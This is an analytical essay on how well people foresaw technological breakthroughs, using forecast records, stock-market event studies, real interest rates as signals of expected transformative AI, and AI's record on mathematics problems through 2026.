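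The 59%, if it is right, is the share of key papers that had a clinical aim, not the share of medical advances that doctors foresaw. Each advance rested on about 53 key papers, so about 31 would have had a clinical aim and 22 would not. A historian could use the 31 to show that people had been working towards the advance for years, or the 22 to show that much of it came from scientists who had no idea where their work would lead. Even the scientists who had a clinical aim may not have expected to succeed.

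### Measuring how many breakthroughs people foresaw

None of these studies starts with a random sample of breakthroughs and then searches for dated forecasts by the people who later profited from them. In 2018 Kott and Perconti called technologies that forecasters had missed a major topic for future work. But the headline result of their 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, was again a hit rate, "76% or better".

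A direct study of coverage could be fairly small. If researchers drew 100 breakthroughs at random and found earlier forecasts for 30, they could put the true share at roughly 21% to 39%. Compiling a fair list to draw from would be harder, since most lists favour famous breakthroughs.

Researchers would also need to search for forecasts of technologies that never arrived. A 2010 report on disruptive technologies from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, says that useful warnings existed before Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11. Without a count of similar warnings that came to nothing, such findings don't show how much anyone could have known. If researchers found forecasts for 30 of 100 real breakthroughs and for 30 of 100 plausible technologies that failed, the forecasts would not have helped tell the two groups apart.

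The forecasters in these collections were mostly futurists, officials, military analysts and panels of experts. Few of them stood to profit from a particular technology, so even perfect forecasts would be little evidence of what the people who later profited had expected.

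## Whether investors and established firms saw the gains coming

Established firms and investors did stand to profit from particular technologies, and their patents, budgets and trades are a record of what they expected.

### Uses that the owners missed

A firm can own an invention without foreseeing its uses. *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, collects examples, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

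His best-known example is the laser. Charles Townes, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work behind it, recalled in 1968 that the patent department at Bell Labs had at first refused to patent the idea because "optical waves had never been of any importance to communications". He was recalling events from about ten years earlier. Bell Labs did apply for a patent in July 1958, under the title "Masers and Maser Communications System", so somebody there had already thought of using the idea for communications.

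The lawyers also had a point, because a laser was little use to a telephone company without glass fibres clear enough to carry its light over long distances. Once engineers had both, capacity rose from 138 simultaneous conversations on the best transatlantic cable of 1966 to 40,000 on the first fibre-optic one in 1988, according to Rosenberg.

The evidence on radio and computers includes statements from the time. In 1915 J. J. Carty, a telephone company's chief engineer, said the wireless telephone would serve mainly "to reach inaccessible places where wires cannot be strung". He was thinking of what his own network lacked, which did not include broadcasting to a mass audience. In 1956, two years after General Electric began running its payroll on a computer, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said that if a machine built to solve differential equations also suited a department store's billing,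 it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered".

One of Rosenberg's examples is weaker than he suggests. He takes the title of Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent, which mentions only telegraphy, as a sign that Bell didn't grasp what he had invented. But the patent claims a method of transmitting "vocal or other sounds", so Bell knew that it could carry speech.

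Rosenberg attributes these failures to people judging an invention by its first, primitive form. The early computer ENIAC had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, and few businesses would have wanted one. To see the market for computers, a firm had to foresee much better machines, other inventions such as the transistor, and new uses. If it had an even and independent chance of foreseeing each, it would foresee all three only one time in eight.

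Nelson (1959) thought that new firms had often been necessary because established firms failed to see the profit in radical inventions, and he gave radio and the jet engine as examples. But he was looking back at inventions that succeeded, so his evidence has the same selection effect as collections of expert blunders.

### How much of the gain an innovator keeps

A firm may pass up an invention it understands well because it expects to keep little of the value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War had captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations (the benefit to everyone after costs). According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, which summarises his work, innovators start with about 7%, but their share shrinks over time. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended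 the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

At that rate, an invention worth $1 trillion to society is worth $22 billion to the innovator. If the innovator gives it a 5% chance of success, its expected value to them is $1.1 billion before development costs. A refusal that looks shortsighted a century later may have been reasonable, because the expected gain was much smaller than the invention's eventual value to society.

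The 2.2% doesn't measure foresight. Even a firm that foresaw all the gains would keep little of them if competitors could copy its invention, and a strong patent could make a firm rich from gains it hadn't expected. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show that a few firms kept a great deal.

An example from Nordhaus, based on the internet boom, suggests that investors can be right about a technology and wrong about who will gain from it. Suppose that internet and computer businesses made up 5% of the economy, and that their productivity growth rose from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the gains, their firms' value would rise by about $6 trillion, which is close to the actual rise in share values between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2%, and the value fell in proportion, the rise would be only about $150 billion.

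### How a share price reveals expectations

If an advance would add *V* to a firm's value and investors think it has probability *p*, the share price should already include *pV*. When the advance arrives, the firm's value rises by the remaining (1 − *p*)*V*. If it fails, the value falls by *pV*. Here is what happens when *V* is $5 billion:

| Probability beforehand | Already in the price | Rise on success | Fall on failure |
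|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.1 billion | $4.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 20% | $1.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 90% | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

A rise of 0.8*V* therefore implies a probability of 20%, or 2.3 bits of surprise. However, historians can see the rise but not *V*. A rise of $4 billion could mean an advance worth $5 billion that investors had thought 20% likely, or one worth $8 billion that they had thought 50% likely. To find the probability, a researcher needs a separate estimate of what the advance was worth to the firm. Later profits are a poor guide because investors didn't know them at the time.

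Economists isolate the effect of news with an event study, which works like this:

1. They choose a quiet period before the event and measure how the share usually moves with the whole market. Suppose it rises 1.5% whenever the market rises 1%.
2. They use this to predict the share's movement around the event. If the market rises 2% on the day of the news, the share should rise 3%.
3. They subtract the prediction from what happened. If the share rose 10%, the abnormal return is 7%.
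4. They add up the abnormal returns over the days in the chosen window, and compare the total with the share's ordinary fluctuations.

A one-day window misses much of the rise if insiders trade early, as the managers in Ahuja and colleagues' patent study did. But a longer window lets in more unrelated news. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day, it will vary by about 9% over 20 trading days, so a 7% rise over that period may be ordinary variation.

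### The fuel of the hydrogen bomb

Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, may have carried out the first event study in 1954, when he tried to work out the secret fuel of the new hydrogen bomb. He identified firms that produced possible ingredients and traced their share prices over the preceding months. Lithium Corporation of America stood out. Alchian once recalled that its price rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. Acquisition Talk's *Alchian discovers classified nuclear data in 1954 using stock prices* (2020) quotes another recollection, in which the price rose from $2 to about $10. Alchian circulated a memorandum within RAND and was almost immediately told to withdraw it.

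Alchian correctly inferred from share prices that the bomb's fuel was lithium. Officials confiscated and destroyed his memorandum, according to Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, but old newspapers still contain the prices, so other people can repeat the analysis without relying on Alchian's memory. Newhard found that price movements in early 1954, when the United States tested a lithium-fueled bomb, fitted Alchian's inference, and that growing demand for lithium justified the later gains. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, confirmed the original finding with more rigorous tests, though the results depended somewhat on which period he used to define normal returns.

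Alchian could have picked the wrong metal by chance. If he had followed ten firms, and each had a 5% chance of its share price tripling for unrelated reasons, there would have been a 40% chance that at least one would triple. His result is more impressive because the physics later confirmed it.

The price probably rose because some people knew that the government was buying lithium or had seen the company's orders grow. They could have bought shares without knowing anything about how the bomb worked. Investors had therefore identified a firm that would gain from a breakthrough, although many of them, like most of the public, did not know what the breakthrough was.

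### Whether the market of the 1970s foresaw computers

Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) make a much bolder claim in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, which is that investors foresaw the computer revolution a decade early and that this caused share prices to collapse. American shares were worth more than a year's national output in 1972, but only 45% of it in 1974. Their value stayed low for about ten years, then climbed to more than twice annual output by 2000. The paper explains this pattern by assuming that investors anticipated information technology by early 1973, that established firms resisted it, and that the threat of takeover was too weak to make them change until the mid-1980s.

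Good news for the economy could lower share prices because the firms that would benefit didn't exist yet. Suppose listed firms make steady profits, and investors learn that newcomers with computers will take half of those profits after year ten. At a discount rate of 7%, profits after year ten make up about half of the listed firms' present value, so their shares should fall by about 25% immediately. The newcomers may eventually be worth more than the old firms lose, but nobody can buy their shares until they are listed. In the 2001 published version of their paper, Hobijn and Jovanovic describe this as new capital destroying old capital with a lag.

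The theory is ingenious, but it assumes that investors anticipated the technology, which is what a historian would want to establish. A fall in share prices is evidence of anticipation only if other causes can't explain it, and the collapse coincided with an oil crisis and high inflation. Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that their theory explains some facts that oil prices, greater volatility and bubbles do not, but several causes could have contributed.

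The date of the decline is also uncertain. An earlier paper, *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999), placed it in the late 1960s and attributed it to investors' belief that old technologies had lost momentum or would give way to computers. Intel began selling its first microprocessor in November 1971, after the late 1960s but more than a year before the crash. If the same explanation can fit a decline starting in either 1968 or 1973, the date gives it little support. Client letters or research notes from those years advising investors to sell shares in established firms because of computers would be much better evidence.

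### Nvidia and DeepSeek

The beneficiaries of AI were themselves surprised on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value, or roughly $590 billion. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivalled leading American systems at reasoning. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of R1's underlying model used less than $6 million worth of computing.

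Investors may have suddenly expected AI companies to need far fewer chips. But cheaper AI could also increase demand for chips, since people use more of something when it costs less. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this argument at the time, and if he was right, the fall was an overreaction. Investors may also have worried that cheap competition would leave American AI companies with less money to spend on chips, regardless of how many they needed.

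The delay makes it harder to tell which news made the shares fall. R1 had been public for four full trading days before the fall, and the cost figure for about a month. DeepSeek's app became very popular in America over the weekend just before the fall, so investors may have been reacting to publicity rather than to the technical advance. An event study with a one-day window around R1's release would have missed the fall.

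The size of the fall also doesn't show how improbable investors had thought such news was. If they had given it a 10% chance, a fall of $590 billion implies that the news took about $660 billion off Nvidia's value in total. If they had given it a 50% chance, the total was $1.18 trillion, half of which was already in the price.

### Interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

An AI that transformed the whole economy should affect more than chip makers' shares. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, or dead, in 20 years, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. The real rate should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to bring explosive growth or human extinction.

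The standard formula for this is

r = ρ + γg,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future for its own sake, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real rate should be 3%. If consumption grows by 30% a year, it should be 31%. An annual risk of extinction works like an addition to *ρ*, so with ordinary growth and a 5% risk each year, the rate should be about 8%.

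Actual rates were far below such levels. *AGI and the EMH* reports that the American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and that the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

In a longer paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, they defined the two scenarios as global growth above 30% a year and human extinction. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, they also found that higher real rates had tended to precede faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. These periods overlap heavily, so the evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests, but surveys of growth expectations also supported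 the link. They thought share prices were a less useful guide, because the prospect of extinction would lower them and higher interest rates could cancel out the benefit of faster growth.

Low interest rates are weaker evidence than they seem against investors expecting transformative AI. Suppose investors think it may arrive in exactly 15 years and raise growth from 2% to 30%. With a rate of time preference (*ρ*) of 1% and a coefficient of relative risk aversion (*γ*) of 1, a promise to pay $1 in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays normal. If AI arrives, the promise is worth less than one cent, because people will be rich enough to hardly need the dollar. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is the price of the promise today, which determines the 30-year rate.

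| Probability investors give to AI in 15 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A 10% chance of transformative AI adds only about a third of a percentage point to the rate the formula predicts. Without any AI, the formula predicts 3%, which was already 1.4 points above the actual rate at the end of 2022. An error of that size could easily hide the effect of a 10% chance, but the effect would be hard to miss if investors were nearly certain of transformative AI.

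Other objections challenge the link between AI and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that economic growth is "not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar matters less to people in the future. But if it brings goods nobody can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, people may want to save for them. Extreme deflation could also distort the figures, because American inflation-linked bonds repay at least their original value even if prices fall. Investors who expected AI to make goods much cheaper might therefore accept a lower rate on these bonds.

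Economic models disagree on whether expectations of transformative AI raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. Competition for wealth then raises one-year rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. A year later, Maresca published another model in which AI could lower rates, because the gains go to people who own risky assets, while savers who hold government bonds expect to become poorer and want to save more.

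### What bonds did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates changed when AI companies released new models, rather than the level of rates. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

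After good news about AI, long-term rates fell on both ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds. They fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Rates should have risen if investors took transformative AI seriously and the simple theory was right.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be chance by repeating the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, and after correcting for testing many kinds of bond, they found that changes as large as the real ones would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With a 30-day window the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

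They then divided the releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that seemed to be good news about progress. The probability of such a large change by chance was below 1% with the shorter window and 4% with the longer one.

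The finding was fairly robust to leaving out individual releases or controlling for economic news, but releases came so often in 2025 that their windows overlap heavily. Some releases also coincided with other events. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant, although yields still fell.

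Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but what investors expect it to do is much less clear. In a simple model, the average AI release would have lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these effects add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points. It seems unlikely that three years of rapid progress in AI convinced investors that the economy would grow 1.5 points a year more slowly, so the model is probably missing something.

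Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields can fall even if investors don't expect slower growth. Faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should also fall when a promising AI model comes out, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price. Economists have also suggested that AI may enrich people who save most of what they gain, and that their extra savings push yields down.

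None of these theories clearly explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. One reason may be that the bad news was mild. Even around the 13 disappointing releases, the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the other releases.

The kind of release may matter too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A theory about AI progress in general would also have to explain that difference. Nvidia's shares reacted sharply to DeepSeek but showed no consistent movement around the 30 releases in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample.

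In a University of Chicago poll from February 2026, reported in Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), nearly 60% of economists thought AI would likely have a negligible impact on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. They may doubt that AI will be transformative, or they may expect opposing effects to cancel out.

Technology companies have meanwhile committed far more money. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that capital spending by the five firms building most AI infrastructure rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. They use this spending to estimate what growth the firms must expect, in a model where occasional booms make AI about 2.7 times as productive. Spending this much strongly suggests that the firms take such a boom seriously, but they needn't think it likely. If missing a boom would cost a firm five times as much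 as building data centres it didn't need, any chance above one in six would justify the investment.

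## Forecasts of AI's own advances and what happened

Published forecasts are a better guide than company budgets to how likely people think an advance in AI is. Since about 2020, forecasters have made numerical forecasts with deadlines for particular tests of AI. Enough of those deadlines have passed that AI has a fuller record of forecasts and outcomes than flight or nuclear energy ever had.

### Tests that AI passed early

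In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published the results of a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on four tests. One of these, MATH, consists of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time got 6.9% of them right. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. But Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to what the forecasters had expected for June 2025. Their forecasts were also too low on a test of general knowledge, but a little too high on a test of how well image-recognition systems withstand tampering, so the forecasters weren't simply biased against AI.

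In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school students. Its superforecasters, people who had done outstandingly well in earlier forecasting contests, thought AI had almost no chance of a gold medal by 2025. At about the same time, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published their own probabilities because they disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

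| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprise when it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Institute's subject experts | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky | at least 16% | at most 2.6 bits |

The result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by odds of at least two to one, and over the superforecasters by about seven to one. This is modest evidence, since it comes from a single event. The superforecasters were the most surprised, which is more telling because they had the best general record of anyone in the table. They may have assumed that things would change as slowly as usual, which works well for most questions about politics and economics.

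In 2026, the institute concluded that recent test scores suggested a similar error, with the median member of its current expert panel substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts about mathematics may be unusually prone to this mistake. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, an essay that appeared after the Olympiad result, points out that a computer can check mathematical answers cheaply, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems without paying people to mark its work. The essay predicts much slower progress on tasks such as running a small business, where good performance is hard to verify.

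### Predictions that ran ahead of events

Other forecasters have expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. When they graded their own predictions for 2025, they found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's 32 months of events would take 49 months and end around May 2029. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own error. Some of them had thought a later date more likely when they published the scenario, so the shortfall against their actual beliefs is smaller.

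Forecasters on Metaculus have moved their predictions both earlier and later. One of the site's questions asks when a single "weakly general" AI system will pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test and an old video game. At the start of 2022, the median answer was in the early 2040s. By 2023 it had fallen to about 2026, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. The 2023 forecast was too optimistic, but the July 2026 forecast was still more than ten years earlier than the one from the start of 2022. Because one system must pass every test, a single awkward requirement can delay the date even if AI improves rapidly at everything else.

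Driverless cars are an older example. In April 2019 Elon Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first small robotaxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Musk was speaking to investors, and Tesla raised over $2 billion within two weeks, so the forecast is weak evidence of what he privately believed.

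The forecasts that were too low were mostly about written tests, while Musk's was about cars driving themselves safely in traffic. But *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on some written tests, so the type of task can't explain all the errors.

### The unit distance problem

In 2026 AI began to settle well-known problems that nobody had solved before, unlike those in the MATH test and the Olympiad.

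Suppose you place *n* points on a flat sheet. How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Paul Erdős noticed that a finer grid does better:

1. Take a grid with points one step apart. Two points that are 1 step apart in one direction and 8 in the other are √65 steps apart, because 1² + 8² = 65.
2. Points that are 4 and 7 steps apart are also √65 apart, because 4² + 7² = 65.
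3. Counting every direction, each point away from the edges has 16 neighbours at this distance.
4. Shrink the grid until √65 steps equal one unit. There are now about 8*n* pairs.

Larger numbers can be written as the sum of two squares in more ways, so the number of pairs per point can keep growing, but only very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs among *n* points is eventually smaller than *n*^(1+δ).

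On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of *n*. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the number of points must grow by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹ for the guaranteed number of pairs per point to double, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed δ > 0.

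Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Each system forms a grid in many dimensions, which the proof projects onto the plane. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

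Most people who knew the problem well had expected the opposite answer. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes there that he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. "Look for a counterexample" is one of only two obvious hints, so it would normally be worth one bit, but he thinks it was worth more here because hardly anyone believed a counterexample existed. The hint would have been worth 4.3 bits to a mathematician who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false.

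Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample and failed. He had thought of using more and more complicated number systems, but found the idea intimidating because such attempts often go wrong. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who checked the proof could have found a counterexample themselves a month earlier if someone had assembled them and told them to look for one.

A later experiment gives Wood some support. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model released before OpenAI's announcement. Without internet access, the system reached the same central idea in 15 rounds of exploration. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers already knew that an AI could solve the problem when they chose it. Still, an existing model may have been able to find the idea before anyone asked it to, in which case experts who judged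 AI by its published results would have underestimated it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed a conjecture about rules that move every point in space to a new position, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication of the coordinates. A rule's Jacobian determinant is the factor by which it changes the volume of a tiny region, with a minus sign if it also mirrors the region. If this factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule never flattens space around any point, and Keller thought that another rule of the same kind could then always reverse it. That would mean two different points could never land in the same place.

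On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes his post, which thanks Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem and Anthropic's model Claude Fable for working on it during the World Cup final. The rule sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point with these three coordinates:

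- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map doubles every volume and produces a mirror image, so its determinant is −2 everywhere. But *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reports that it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

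By the next morning, someone had also checked the result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with a different program, so there is hardly any doubt about this result.

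Mathew told Roytburg that people could see the answer was correct, but that it would be nice to tell a story about why. Two days later David Speyer gave a geometric explanation, in which the rule sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) used this picture to build counterexamples in every higher dimension. Arno van den Essen, who had written a monograph on the conjecture, described *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). As with Fermat's Last Theorem, specialists made rapid progress once they had the new idea. The two-dimensional case is still open.

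### From one proof to hundreds

OpenAI followed the May result with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. On 8 September it published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the paper presents a proof that a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours.

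A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and a single agent had produced nearly all the results from a single prompt. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made significant progress on about 9% of them. Hisano and Sornette estimated that mathematicians settle famous conjectures at a rate of 1% a year, so settling 9% would take them nearly ten years. The comparison is rough, because many of the 4,000 problems were probably easier than famous conjectures and some of the results are only partial.

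Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the solutions took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. In one respect this is a much bigger change than the Navier–Stokes proof, because many people can afford that much computing, whereas few could afford 10,000 agents.

Two larger claims followed. On 26 October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Such a proof would solve half of another Millennium problem. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is considered by many mathematicians to be the most important open problem in their field.

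People have checked these results to very different degrees.

| Result | What people have checked |
|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | Nine mathematicians verified and simplified the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Two proof-checking programs and simple arithmetic confirm it |
| Navier–Stokes, September | The Lean proof runs, but does not match the written paper |
| 722 manuscripts, October | Many have Lean proofs, others do not |
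| Yang–Mills existence, October | Five physicists checked that the Lean code addresses the right problem |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the Lean proof |

Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, but people still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen and colleagues found a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

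For Yang–Mills, the physicists published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines and came with no ordinary paper, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI, was circulating among mathematicians before Alpöge's announcement. If that draft holds up, a human may have reached the same result at about the same time.

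### What mathematicians had predicted

The research group Epoch AI interviewed several leading mathematicians around the end of 2024. Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. About eighteen months later, OpenAI's model produced its unit distance proof in one attempt. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years, with a range from more than one year to less than a hundred. His forecast could still be right.

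Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had bet at three-to-one odds that by early 2030 no AI would be able to regularly produce papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, for about $100,000 each. In an interview with Epoch AI from no later than March 2026, he said that the 25% chance of losing implied by those odds now felt a little low. He also predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problem on its own in the next ten years, and put the chance of anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis in that time at about 15%.

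OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within months. Litt's ten-year forecast gave the Riemann proof a 15% chance, which amounts to 2.7 bits of surprise. If he had spread the 15% evenly over the decade, he would have given the first year about 1.6%, and the surprise would be 6.0 bits. Litt's bet is harder to settle because someone would have to judge how many of the later results are as good as the unit distance proof, which Gowers would have recommended to the *Annals* "without any hesitation".

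Litt's doubts were sensible, because he had not seen models invent a technique, make an interesting definition or have a useful idea about a deep problem, and he thought major conjectures would need all of these. He was right that a large gap remained, but wrong about how long it would take to close. Greg Burnham, who interviewed him, later said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that mathematicians tend to comment on what AI can do now without asking where it is heading.

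The same thing happened much faster to Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean at Imperial College London. In July 2026 he told Roytburg that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof. Three months later, OpenAI claimed a 1,147-page proof. Buzzard was describing the present, not forecasting, but a reader might easily have inferred from his remark that such proofs were some way off.

Some people came closer, including the writer L Rudolf L. A comment on *Superhuman math AI* quotes his February 2025 scenario, in which AI wins Olympiad gold and Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem with an enormous amount of computing, all by the end of 2026. He named the wrong company but was right about nearly everything else. Many people were publishing scenarios at the time, though, so one close match is only weak evidence of skill.

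People's actions also provide some evidence of what they expected. Quanta Magazine describes the mathematician van Doorn, who was still better than AI but didn't know how long that would last. He wanted to finish his projects while they could still be his own, and in October 2025 he started work on an Erdős problem from 1981. He described his motive from memory, but his comments on the problem's web page are dated.

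Even OpenAI may have underestimated its model. In May it wrote that such progress was "not unexpected", but Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company set its model to work on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. If OpenAI had thought success likely, it would have had good reason to try sooner.

The mathematicians' reactions also suggest what they had expected. In April 2026, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, listed the unit distance problem among the ten best. He thought AI would eventually make progress on a couple of the ten, but he didn't expect it within a month. Gowers misunderstood the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine doing that by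 trying many things and getting lucky. He still expected, correctly, that AI would solve many more problems soon.

In July, Understanding AI spoke to more than twenty mathematicians at a congress in Philadelphia, and a good number still expected AI to help rather than replace them. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, thought people would continue to supply the theories while AI handled technical details. Tsimerman, who had also won one, was confident that AI would very soon surpass professional mathematicians at what they currently do, and he was leaving to join OpenAI's safety team. Giving up the usual career of a Fields medallist is much stronger evidence of belief than an interview. Tao warned that a computer might soon verify a major result that no human could understand or explain, which is close to what happened with Yang–Mills.

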